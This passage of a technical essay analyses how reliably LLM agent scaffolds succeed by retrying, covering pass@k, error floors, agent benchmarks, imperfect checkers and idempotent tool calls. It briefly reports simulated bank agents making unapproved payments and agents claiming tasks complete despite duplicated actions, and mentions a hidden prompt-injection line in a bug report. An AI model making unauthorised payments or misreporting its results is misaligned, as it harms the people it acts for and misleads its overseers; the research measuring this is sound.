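The stages may also have different chances of success. If three stages succeed with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1, the pipeline takes 13.3 steps on average. Dividing the four stages by their average chance, 0.7, gives only 5.7. Using the lowest chance for all four stages gives 40, which is a valid upper bound on the average number of steps.

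Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a model's performance can also drift during a run, for example as its context window fills up. Their theorem assumes a fixed $\delta$, but the argument still works if every attempt at every stage succeeds with probability at least $\delta$, whatever happened earlier in the run. Each stage then takes at most $1/\delta$ steps on average, so the average total is at most $4/\delta$.

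### Retrying after a conflict

Attempts can also fail because of other agents. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, describes a server through which several agents read and change shared text. When an agent submits a change, the server rejects it if something the agent read has changed in the meantime. The agent then reads the new version and tries again, up to a retry limit of $K$ attempts. If each attempt meets a conflict with probability $c$, the formula for success within the limit is

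$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - c^K$$

This is the geometric bound with $d = 1 - c$. With 16 agents writing to the same data, Khan reports a conflict rate of 0.856, so $d = 0.144$. The paper gives a 47% chance of success within the default limit of five attempts and states that 95% requires 19 attempts. Both figures are slightly off. The chance of success within five attempts is $1 - 0.856^5$, or 54%. Nineteen attempts reach 94.8%, so 95% requires 20.

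Conflicts that arrive in bursts create a larger uncertainty. Khan notes that the formula assumes independent conflicts, and advises at least doubling the number of attempts when they cluster. Even without independence, forty attempts give a 95% chance of success if the chance of conflict on each attempt, given that all earlier ones were rejected, stays at or below about 0.928. If a burst pushes the conflict rate above that and keeps it there, forty attempts aren't enough.

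Khan advises an agent that reaches its retry limit to wait and then open a new session, so the agent also needs a limit on the number of sessions.

In a test with four agents designing data pipelines, the server rejected about 15 changes per run on average, and every agent still got at least one change accepted. Four agents are a much easier case than 16. The conflict rate depends on how many agents are working and what they share, so a rate measured for one team doesn't carry over to another.

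### What the number depends on

Unlike the repair agent's safety proof, the 97% holds only if $d$ really is at least 0.3, and someone has to measure that.

If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts on similar bugs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 22% to 40%. At 22%, thirteen attempts all fail about 4% of the time, compared with about 1% at 30%. The measurement also has to include attempts made after several failures, because the later attempts in a run are made under those conditions.

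The rate varies between tasks and models too. Dantas and colleagues list published success rates from 0.36 to 0.88 for code-related tasks. For writing loop invariants, two of the sources they cite report 0.36 and 0.78, which would put $4/\delta$ at 11.1 and 5.1 steps. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a harder set of bugs can change $d$ even if the scaffold stays the same, so the operator has to measure $d$ again.

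Dantas and colleagues suggest tracking the success rate over recent attempts and resetting the context or raising the temperature when that rate falls below 0.3. But a short record is unreliable, because over 20 attempts a model with a true rate of 0.3 will often have an observed rate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. A reset may also fail to raise the rate, and then the theorem no longer applies.

Knowing $d$ does help with the previous section's question of how many failures in a row should raise an alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off after 20. If attempts succeed independently with probability 0.3, bad luck alone sets it off about once in 4,200 attempts. If that probability drops to 0.05, the alarm goes off after about 36 attempts on average.

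None of this protects against an attacker who controls the input. A bug report might contain the hidden instruction "reply only with an apology". If the model follows it, the chance of success is zero on every attempt, and measurements on ordinary bug reports would not have revealed this. Khan also assumes that agents cooperate. A malicious agent that kept changing the shared data could push the conflict rate close to 1 for everyone else.

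## Do real models succeed if asked often enough?

In the previous section, ten attempts gave the repair agent a 97% chance of merging a working patch, provided that every attempt at the bug succeeds with probability at least 0.3. Several research groups have run models on the same tasks dozens or hundreds of times, so we can check how often such a condition holds. It holds for many tasks, but most collections of tasks also contain some that the model solves very rarely or never, and you can't see these from an average success rate.

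### What pass@k measures

The standard measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at task $i$ succeeds with the same probability $p_i$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass}_i@k = 1 - (1-p_i)^k$$

This is the geometric bound with an exact rate in place of a minimum. Benchmarks usually report the average of these values over their tasks, and we can't compute that average from the average of the $p_i$.

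Suppose a model's attempts succeed half the time on each of 80% of tasks and never on the other 20%. Its average success rate per attempt is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$. The table compares the failures predicted from that average with the true ones.

| Attempts | Unsolved, predicted from the 40% average | Unsolved in truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 20.1% |
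| 20 | 0.004% | 20.0% |

Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, the average success rate overestimates how well repeated attempts work, because the easy tasks are solved in the first few attempts and the hard ones remain. In the example, two thirds of the tasks still unsolved after three attempts are impossible. The chance that the next attempt succeeds has therefore fallen from 40% to 17%, although the model has not become worse at any task.

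Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, a separate paper from Liu's λ_A, give a formula that includes the error floor, which is the share of tasks with $p_i = 0$. If the floor is $f$ and each attempt at any other task fails with probability $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{share unsolved after } k \text{ attempts} = f + (1-f)\,\varepsilon^k$$

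In the example, $f = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The formula is exact only if all solvable tasks are equally hard, which real tasks rarely are.

### Why the average falls so slowly

Retries can also become less effective even when every task is possible. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed repeated attempts by the Pythia models, a family of open language models, at 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for $\text{pass}_i@k$ predicts. But the average failure rate over all the problems fell only as a power law, $a k^{-b}$. An exponential removes the same fraction of the remaining failures with every extra attempt, while a power law does so only with every doubling of the attempts.

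The average failure rate falls slowly because many problems have a tiny success rate. After $k$ attempts, the model has probably solved the problems whose success rate $p_i$ is well above $1/k$ and probably not those whose $p_i$ is well below it. So the average failure rate is roughly the share of problems with a success rate below $1/k$, and it can fall only as fast as that share does. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent $b$ exactly when the density of success rates near zero behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$.

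For a simple case, let the success rates be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

For a task picked at random, the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, the second (if the first failed) with probability 1/3, the third with probability 1/4, and so on. This is the shrinking sequence from the previous section, which succeeds with probability one but takes infinitely many attempts on average. That section gave no reason for the shrinking. Here the chances shrink only because we don't know which task we were given, since each task's own chance never changes.

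Real exponents can be much smaller than the 1 in this case. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) estimates 0.34 for a small Llama model on short programming problems and 0.12 for a coding agent on real GitHub issues. If those power laws continued, halving the share of unsolved problems would take about 8 times as many attempts for the Llama model and about 320 times as many for the coding agent.

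Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common in benchmarks partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to study neat patterns. The bugs on a company's own list may have a different spread of difficulty.

### Telling a floor from a slow decline

Stochastic fairness is a true assumption if every task has some chance of success, however small, because the model then eventually solves each one with probability one. It is false if some tasks have no chance at all, and no finite experiment can distinguish the two cases.

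A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts will still fail 32 times in a row 72% of the time. It would need 459 attempts to have a 99% chance of at least one success. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that their models might still solve, with more attempts, the tasks they left unsolved after 32.

The experiment also shows that a model's first attempt reveals little about whether it will eventually solve a problem. It tested eight models on addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10, using numbers of one to ten digits, with 50 problems for each of the 320 combinations of model, operation, base and length. With 32 attempts per problem, the models solved all 50 problems in 235 combinations and left at least one unsolved in the other 85. They solved every addition problem in base 10, but on average left 40% of the multiplication problems in base 7 unsolved.

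The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of the three-digit additions in base 7 at the first attempt and 98% within 32. It solved none of the multiplications of seven or more digits in the same base, even within 32 attempts. A scaffold that retries would therefore help with the additions but not the multiplications, though the two success rates are hard to tell apart after only a few tries.

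Schaeffer and colleagues propose a way to forecast pass@k slightly beyond the number of attempts made. They fit a smooth curve to the measured success rates, including the number of problems with no successes. On artificial data, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. But a smooth curve puts no tasks at a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast assumes there is no floor of tasks that the model never solves.

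### Agents on terminal tasks

Agents that take many steps show the same pattern as models that answer in a single step. In *Blind Spots* (2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary tested three models on two sets of command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a repository. Each model attempted every task 32 times. Each attempt began in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the starting environment, and the task's own tests graded the result.

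On the easier set of 100 tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 42.0% of attempts and solved 85.0% of the tasks at least once. On the harder set of 89 tasks, the figures were 21.6% and 56.2%. Repetition helps a great deal, but much less than it would if every task had the average success rate. At a uniform 42%, fewer than one in 30 million tasks in the easier set would remain unsolved after 32 attempts, but 15 of the 100 did.

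GLM-5.2, a far larger model, solved 72.8% of the easier tasks in one attempt and 92.0% within 32. Some tasks that Qwen never solved were easy for GLM-5.2. For example, it succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts at an authentication task that Qwen failed all 32 times. So a floor, if there is one, depends on both the model and the task, and switching to another model can solve a task that a thirty-third attempt with the same model probably won't.

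It would help if the model could identify such tasks in advance. Suvarna and colleagues asked each model to estimate its chance of success before starting. Qwen estimated an 88% chance on the authentication task. Across the easier set, Qwen's estimates were 38 percentage points too high on average, and GLM-5.2's were 13 points too high.

### Agents in a simulated bank

The problem might have been that the models were small, so *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) is a useful comparison. This benchmark contains 50 tasks in two simulated banks, such as reconciling returned payments or settling a loan. In half of them the agent gets one assignment, and in the other half it also deals with a simulated employee who supplies information, approves actions and changes instructions. Four strong models from late 2026 made eight attempts at each task. An attempt was a *full pass* if it met every requirement.

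| Model | Setting (25 tasks each) | Attempts that fully passed | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | One assignment | 38.5% | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One assignment | 42.0% | 8 | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | One assignment | 34.0% | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | One assignment | 55.0% | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | With employee | 36.5% | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | With employee | 44.0% | 7 | 2 |
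| Grok 4.7 | With employee | 36.5% | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | With employee | 42.5% | 11 | 5 |

If all 25 tasks in a row of the table were equally hard for the model, we would expect it to fail all eight attempts on fewer than one task, on average. The models failed all eight attempts on between 3 and 11 tasks.

The last two rows also show that pass@k and reliability can favour different models. Sol passed a larger share of attempts than Grok, but Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once and Sol only 14. A scaffold that can retry and recognise success would do better with Grok. Without retries, Sol is the better choice, since it passed five tasks on every attempt and Grok passed none that consistently. Rupawalla reports this consistency as pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed.

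Many failures repeated the same mistake. In one task, the agent had to divide a partnership's assets among three partners. Gemini got it wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, and both models paid the partners the same wrong amounts every time they failed. Opus and Sol were right every time. On another task, about paying suppliers, all 32 attempts by the four models failed the same check. In the failure that Rupawalla traced, the agent read how much the customer had already borrowed but left it out of the calculation. Eight attempts are too few to show that any of these success rates is zero, but mistakes this consistent make a high rate unlikely.

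These numbers also overstate how well retries work, because every attempt began with the simulated bank in its original state. In 41 of the attempts, an agent made a payment without approval or paid an amount other than the one approved. A real bank can't be reset after such a payment, so a scaffold could retry these tasks only if its checker ran before any money moved.

### Retrying in the same conversation

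The experiments above started every attempt from scratch, but the repair agent keeps the log of every failed attempt in its history. These logs may help the model find the bug or lead it to repeat its mistake.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a model of the second possibility. (This is a separate paper from the RECEIPT study by Yang and colleagues.) An attempt consists of $T$ steps, and all of them must succeed. In the first attempt, each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$. Once a failed attempt is in the context, each step fails with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$, every later one with probability $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$, and

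$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang uses figures that Verdent AI published for its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues. The agent solved 76.1% of the issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If attempts were independent, each with a success rate of 76.1%, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Yang's model matches the observed 81.2% with $p_1 = 0.113$. If each attempt has eight steps, a step in the model fails about seven times as often after a failed attempt as before one.

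Yang chose the model's one free number, $p_1$, to reproduce the one figure, so the match is not evidence for the model. A mixture of solvable and unsolvable issues explains the same data without any harm from the context. If each attempt succeeds with probability 93.7% on 81.2% of the issues and never on the rest, the agent also reaches 76.1% after one attempt and 81.2% after three. It is also unclear from Verdent's description, "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", whether the failed attempts stayed in the context.

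Yang's other data support the mixture. Two agents that started afresh on each attempt also fell far short of the success rate predicted for independent attempts. One rose from 33.2% to 49.5% over five attempts, against a prediction of 86.7%. Yang attributes the shortfall to differences in task difficulty. The same differences must affect Verdent's figures, and could explain some or all of the shortfall there.

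Yang also predicts that clearing the context would let Verdent's agent solve 21% more tasks within three attempts, but nobody has measured this, and under the mixture there would be no gain. The paper's advice on how many steps to put in an attempt is also unsafe, because its proof has a sign error and the recommended number maximizes the quantity it treats as the chance of failure.

Success is still possible if Yang's model is right, because the bound from the previous section holds with $d = p_1$. With Yang's numbers, ten attempts at an issue would all fail about 8% of the time, compared with less than one time in a million for ten fresh starts. Yang's model gives every later attempt the same $p_1$, so it excludes the worse case, in which the chance of success keeps falling as failures accumulate.

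### What a fresh context changes

Deleting the line `history.append(log)` would give the repair agent a fresh context, so every attempt would start from the bug report alone. This would remove the growing-context problem for fairness, and if the model samples its replies at random, the formula for $\text{pass}_i@k$ would apply. But the model could no longer learn from the logs, so it would never succeed if it can't fix the bug from the report alone.

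Meir and colleagues compared the two options directly on grade-school maths problems. After a failure, the model either started afresh or got a prompt that included its previous wrong answer and a note that it was wrong. With a budget of two attempts per problem on average, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 98.2% of the problems with fresh starts and 94.2% with the wrong answer in the prompt. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 97.0% and 97.5%. So the smaller model did a little worse when it saw its earlier failure, and the larger one did about the same. Both models are old and the problems are short, so these results don't show what happens when a current agent has hours of failed work in its context.

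A scaffold can also carry failures from one task to the next. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, describe a tutoring system for Vietnamese schools whose agent keeps a "playbook", a list of lessons from past tasks that goes into every prompt. They tested the method on financial reasoning. In one run of 500 tasks, the agent added lessons to its playbook throughout but still failed 142 tasks, and 115 of these failures (81%) resembled a failure on a later task. This measure is rough, because software judged the resemblance by comparing written descriptions of the errors, and tasks from one benchmark are bound to produce similar errors.

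A second run shows the harm from long contexts more clearly. The agent could add lessons to its playbook but never remove them. After 1,000 training steps, the playbook had 919 entries, or about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and ended at 6.85%, when 72% of the replies contained no final answer that the grader could find. The run did not retry a single task, but it shows that a context full of past lessons can bring the chance of success close to zero. When Nguyen and colleagues let the system revise, merge and delete entries, and showed it related earlier failures, accuracy on the 500-task benchmark rose from 70.0% to 80.5%.

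### Giving up and moving on

A scaffold with many tasks and one budget can treat a failure as evidence that a task is hard. Meir and colleagues propose a rule called *Reset and Discard*, in which the scaffold tries each task once from a fresh start, drops the solved ones, and repeats this with the rest. They compare it with working on each task until it is solved.

Suppose there are 100 tasks like those in the mixture example, 80 that the model solves with probability 1/2 on each attempt and 20 that it never solves. An agent that finishes each task before starting the next will solve about four on average, then reach an impossible one and retry it forever. Under Reset and Discard, the first round of 100 attempts solves 40 tasks on average, the second solves 20 more with 60 attempts, and the third solves 10 more with 40, for a total of 70 tasks solved in 200 attempts.

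Meir and colleagues prove that no way of distributing independent attempts solves more tasks on average than Reset and Discard at any budget, if nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard. They tested the rule by replaying recorded runs of a coding agent on 266 GitHub issues, with 250 runs per issue. To solve a quarter of the issues, Reset and Discard needed 922 attempts, while the one-at-a-time method needed 16,165. For smaller targets, Reset and Discard needed up to 36 times fewer attempts.

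The comparison overstates the practical gain from moving on, because few scaffolds would spend hundreds of attempts on one issue before trying the next. Limiting retries gives much of the gain. On a set of programming problems, with a budget averaging five attempts per problem, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 88.2% when it moved on after each failure, 87.3% when it moved on after two failures, 83.6% after four and 52.2% after eight.

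In the terms of the fairness section, Reset and Discard makes scheduling fair because no task can keep the others from getting their turns. It can't make outcomes fair, and the impossible tasks stay unsolved however many rounds it runs.

### Assumptions about one task and about a class of tasks

The assumption behind the 97% guarantee, that every attempt at every task succeeds with probability at least 0.3, fails these tests. If Qwen had a 30% chance of success on each attempt at the authentication task, the probability of 32 failures in a row would be about 1 in 90,000. Choosing a smaller $d$ doesn't solve the problem, because with enough tasks, at least one will usually have a success probability below it. The 32 failures can neither confirm nor refute the weaker assumption that every task has *some* chance of success, and that assumption doesn't determine how many attempts to budget for.

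The measurements do support a claim about a class of tasks, for example that Qwen solves about 85% of tasks like the 100 easier terminal tasks within 32 attempts from a fresh start. For 85 successes in 100 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 91%. The claim depends on the new tasks coming from the same population as the measured ones, the model and the scaffold staying the same, and a checker that recognises success. The tasks need not be equally hard, and no particular task has to be possible.

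Such a claim lets an operator promise that about 85 of the next 100 tasks will get done and that the agent will report "gave up" on most of the others. The promise is weaker for a single task, which has about an 85% chance of success before the first attempt but, after 32 failures, is probably one of the other 15. At that point the measurements no longer give a reason to expect the next attempt to work.

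## What does it take to keep only the model's good outputs?

In the terminal-task experiments, every task came with tests that detected success, and every attempt began in a fresh container, so a failed attempt left nothing behind. A scaffold that retries until something works needs both the tests and the clean restarts, as does a program that implements angelic choice, meaning choice that favours the goal.

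Floyd's *Nondeterministic algorithms* (1967) showed how to write a program as though its choices were always right, then mechanically translate it into one that tries the alternatives. Programming an agent as though the model's outputs were always good is the same idea.

### One good output or all of them

Dijkstra's *weakest precondition* of code $S$ for a goal $q$, written $\text{wp}(S,q)$, describes all the states from which $S$ is certain to reach $q$. *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) extends it to programs with both angelic and demonic choice by treating a program as a game between an angel, who wants to reach $q$, and a demon, who wants to prevent it. The precondition then describes the states from which the angel has a winning strategy.

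If the angel chooses between $S_1$ and $S_2$, one good option is enough. If the demon chooses, both have to be good:

$$\text{wp}(S_1 \sqcup S_2,\, q) = \text{wp}(S_1, q) \vee \text{wp}(S_2, q) \qquad \text{(angelic)}$$

$$\text{wp}(S_1 \sqcap S_2,\, q) = \text{wp}(S_1, q) \wedge \text{wp}(S_2, q) \qquad \text{(demonic)}$$

Suppose the options are to add 1 or 2 to $x$, and the goal is to make $x$ equal 1 or 2. The angel can reach the goal if $x$ starts at −1, 0 or 1, but the goal is guaranteed against the demon only if $x$ starts at 0.

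A call to a model is a choice among all strings $r$, so "or" becomes "there is" and "and" becomes "for all". For one round of the repair agent, with a merge as the goal, the preconditions are

$$\text{angelic:}\quad \exists r.\; \text{passes}(\text{repo}, \text{parse}(r))$$

$$\text{demonic:}\quad \forall r.\; \text{passes}(\text{repo}, \text{parse}(r))$$

The demonic condition is always false, because the model may return an empty reply, which contains no patch. The angelic condition is true whenever some possible reply contains a patch that passes the tests.

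The angelic condition does not depend on the prompt or the model, so it holds equally for a model that never fixes the bug and one that fixes it on the first attempt. An angelic proof therefore shows that success is reachable but gives no reason to expect it.

### Scaffolds in which nothing could work

Reachability is still worth proving because some scaffolds don't have it. One, mentioned earlier, cuts off every reply before it can contain a patch. Another has a test environment that lacks a library, so every patch fails. With a step budget, both satisfy the earlier theorems about safety and stopping, and only the angelic claim is false for them. Their logs look like those of a sound scaffold with a weak model.

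For a bug that someone has already fixed, we can easily check that a good reply exists. We replace the model with a stub that returns the known fix and run the scaffold. If the scaffold merges the patch, a good reply exists for that bug. If it doesn't, either the scaffold is broken or it needs the fix in another form, and it is useful to know this before blaming the model.

In Back and von Wright's game, the angel also wins if it forces the demon to break an obligation, which is the loophole behind assumption falsification. A useful proof therefore shows that some reply leads to a merge, not just that some reply leads to a broken assumption.

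A scaffold that retries also needs a merge to stay reachable after every failed attempt, as in the fairness proofs. Undoing failed attempts helps keep it reachable.

### Turning angelic choice into search

No computer guesses right every time, so a program has to imitate the angel by search. In the earlier example of placing eight queens on a chessboard, a real program puts a queen in some row, moves on to the next column, and goes back when two queens clash. It needs a test for clashes and a way to remove a queen. There are only eight rows to try in each column, so the search finds a solution if one exists.

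A language model offers far too many possible replies to try them all. Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2025), in *EnCompass*, propose *probabilistic angelic nondeterminism* instead, in which the search draws samples from the model and keeps the best. Their Python library, also called EnCompass, lets the programmer mark the places where a program may branch. One round of the repair agent would look like this:

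```
@encompass.compile
def attempt(repo, bug_report):
    branchpoint()
    reply = model(bug_report)
    patch = parse(reply)
    passed, log = run_tests(repo, patch)
    record_score(passed)
    return passed, patch

passed, patch = attempt(repo, bug_report).search("sampling", num_rollouts=10)
if passed:
    merge(repo, patch)
```

At `branchpoint()`, the library saves the program's position and the values of its variables. The search can return to any saved state, copy it, and run the program from there to the next branch point, where the model may give a different reply. `record_score` records how good a path looks, and the search returns the result with the highest score.

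If all ten patches fail the tests, the search still returns the one with the highest score. The last `if` keeps the program from merging it.

Ordinarily, an outside adversary makes demonic choices and the programmer makes angelic ones (Ong and Kozen, 2026, *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism*). EnCompass falls in between because the scaffold controls which of the model's outputs to keep, but not what the model outputs. The scaffold therefore can't guarantee a good output, and EnCompass's developers don't claim any theorem.

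### Translating Java into Python

The main case study is an agent that translates Java repositories into Python, one file and one method at a time. After each translation, the model writes test inputs and the code to run both versions on them, and the agent compares the outputs. Li and colleagues put a branch point before each of the agent's five model calls and compared several ways of searching:

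- *Global best-of-N* runs the whole agent N times and keeps the best run.
- *Local best-of-N* repeats each step N times and keeps the best result before moving on.
- *Beam search* keeps several of the best partial translations at every step and continues from each.

Copying variables doesn't undo changes to files, so copying alone would have let the branches overwrite one another's work. The researchers therefore wrapped each branch point in a commit to Git, a version-control system, which gave each branch its own version of the repository.

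On a repository of 622 lines, the score rose by about the same amount each time the spending doubled. Beam search over both files and methods did best, though its lead over file-only beam search could be due to chance. At equal cost, it also beat the two simpler approaches overall on four larger repositories of 1,100 to 1,900 lines each. A run cost between about $13.50 and $39.

The line counts are clearer than the accuracy figures. The agent's core program is 597 lines, and adding search to it took 75 new lines with EnCompass and 423 in plain Python. The plain version also needed 20 new functions. In two smaller case studies, EnCompass took 8 and 9 lines, while plain Python took 21 and 27.

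Caltech's *Helping AI Systems Recover from Mistakes and Find Optimal Solutions* reports that accuracy rose from 15 percent to 40 percent, while MIT News describes a boost of 15 to 40 percent, which is a different claim. The paper itself shows the results only as graphs. Accuracy here means the share of model-written tests on which the Java and Python outputs match. The repositories had few tests of their own, so the reported score comes from the same kind of check that the agent uses to judge its own translations. A search that picks the highest score will also select translations whose scores on these tests overstate how correct they are.

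A second case study had a more independent check. The agent had to work out the rule behind each of 60 grid puzzles. The search scored each candidate rule on the solved examples that came with the puzzle, and the final answer was checked against a hidden test grid. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 24.0% of the puzzles in one attempt, 36.3% with the best of 8 and 38.7% with the best of 36. Going from 1 attempt to 8 added 12.3 points, and the next 28 attempts added 2.4.

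### A checker that is sometimes wrong

So far, a "working" patch has meant one that passes the tests. A patch can pass and still be wrong, for example by deleting the feature that contained the bug. Let a "right" patch be one that really fixes the bug, and suppose that

- each attempt is right with probability 10%,
- the tests accept every right patch, and
- the tests accept 5% of the wrong ones.

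A single attempt then leads to a wrong merge with probability $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$ and to some merge with probability 14.5%. The agent stops at the first patch that passes, so the chance that it has merged a wrong patch within $n$ attempts is

$$0.045\,(1 + 0.855 + \dots + 0.855^{\,n-1}) = \frac{0.045}{0.145}\,(1 - 0.855^n)$$

| Attempts allowed | Right patch merged | Wrong patch merged | Nothing merged | Wrong patch merged if no right one exists |
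|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 46% | 23% |
| 10 | 55% | 25% | 21% | 40% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 4% | 64% |

The last column is for a task that the model can't do at all, so every acceptance is a mistake. The agent keeps trying until it accepts a wrong patch or runs out of attempts. With no limit on attempts, it merges a wrong patch with probability one.

On the possible task, 31% of merges are wrong however many attempts the agent gets. On a mixture of tasks, the share grows with the number of attempts. In the earlier example, the model solves 80 tasks half the time and never solves the other 20. With the same 5% error rate, 7% of the accepted outputs are wrong when each task gets one attempt. With up to ten attempts, 13% are wrong, and two thirds of those come from the 20 impossible tasks. Extra attempts that raise pass@k also add wrong outputs from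 tasks the model can't solve.

To keep the risk of accepting a wrong patch below 1% over ten attempts at an impossible task, the tests could accept only about one wrong patch in a thousand. Running the same tests twice doesn't help, because a wrong patch that passed once will normally pass again. A second set of tests that the search never uses can help if it catches different mistakes.

A 5% error rate guarantees nothing against an adversarial model, because if the tests accept even one wrong patch, the model may return it on the first attempt. The original theorem, that the agent never merges a patch that fails the tests, still holds, but its usefulness depends on which wrong patches the tests reject.

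### Actions that took effect but reported an error

The repair agent can discard a failed attempt because the attempt changed only a scratch copy. But if an agent's request to pay an invoice times out, the payment may still have gone through, so a scaffold that retries may pay twice.

"Never pay an invoice twice" is a safety property, and "eventually pay it" is a liveness property. The retry is meant to satisfy the liveness property but breaks the safety property. A later refund doesn't undo the violation, because the customer has still paid twice.

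Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool call *atomic* if its response faithfully reports what happened. They list four ways in which real calls fall short:

1. The call times out after the server has begun the work.
2. The action succeeds, but a check made soon afterwards reads old data.
3. Only part of the action takes effect, possibly with a report of success.
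4. Another program changes the data between the agent's reading and its action.

Their remedy is a wrapper that checks before it retries. After an unclear response, it waits, reads the state of the outside system, and compares that state with the action's intended effect. If the effect is there, the wrapper reports success. If it is missing, the wrapper tries the action again. If the wrapper can't tell, it waits and looks again.

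The wrapper was tested on two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. The comparison favored the wrapper because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking.

A separate test on one task included an agent that checked but never retried. Completion was about 80%, and 20% of runs duplicated an action. With retries allowed after the check, completion was about 72% and duplication 28%. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that the retries helped.

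### Why checking isn't enough

A better check cannot remove the remaining duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) proves this by comparing two situations. In the first, the payment request is lost and will never run. In the second, the request is delayed and will run later. Until it does, the agent sees a timeout and then no sign of a payment in both situations.

Any agent that always completes the payment in the first situation within some time $T$ must send the request again. If the delay in the second situation is longer than $T$ plus the time a payment takes to become visible, the agent sees exactly the same things in both situations before it resends, so it resends in the second one too. The original request then also goes through, and the customer pays twice. Better reasoning doesn't help, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two situations.

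This is also a case where a careless angelic proof gives the wrong answer. In each situation there is a right action, to send the request again in the first and to wait in the second. An angel who can see which situation it is in always wins. A model can't see that, so it needs one action that is right in both:

$$\forall \text{situation}\;\exists\,\text{action} \qquad\text{is weaker than}\qquad \exists\,\text{action}\;\forall \text{situation}$$

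Li measured how often nine recent models duplicated an action in simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. The six strongest models almost never did so when only the confirmation had been lost (0.5% of runs), because they checked first and found that the action had already taken effect. When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs that contained a duplicate.

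A check that can't detect delayed requests even increased duplication. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the strongest models usually consulted a human operator and duplicated 13% of actions. When a service offered a lookup, they relied on it and duplicated about 30%.

Automatic retries by the software beneath the model were even worse. Many software libraries resend a request after a timeout without reporting this to the calling program. When this behaviour was added, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

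Waiting solves the problem if the delay has a known limit. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a scaffold that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got 84% right and took about 50 simulated minutes per run.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, and so is restoring a backup if nothing changes between the two restores, but charging a card is not.

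An *idempotency key* makes such an operation safe to repeat. The caller attaches a unique label to the request and sends the same label with every retry. The service records each label it receives. If a label arrives again, the service returns the result of the first request without repeating the operation.

The table shows how many payments each choice produces after a timeout and a lookup that finds nothing. It follows *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026). The two papers described earlier are by other authors named Liu.

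| Action | Request never ran | Request still on its way | Paid, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row gives one payment in every column, so it is the single action that is right in all three situations.

Li proves that sending the request with the same key until a confirmation arrives produces exactly one effect. At most one copy takes effect because all copies carry the same key, assuming only that the service honours keys. At least one takes effect under the further assumption, a fairness assumption, that the service eventually confirms the request. If the service stays down forever, the customer's payment never goes through, but the customer still can't be charged twice.

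In Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed keys accepted them. When all eleven accepted keys, with no other change, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

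### Who should choose the key

Models don't always pick the right key. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the original key, a full description of how the service treated keys, and a useless extra key. When the prompt labeled the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the original in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the useless key in 11, and didn't retry in the other 19. When the prompt labeled the same key an "Alternative key string", Luna used the original in 39 of 40. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right every time, though the test covered only four simple tasks.

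A scaffold can avoid the question by creating the key itself:

```
def pay(invoice, budget):
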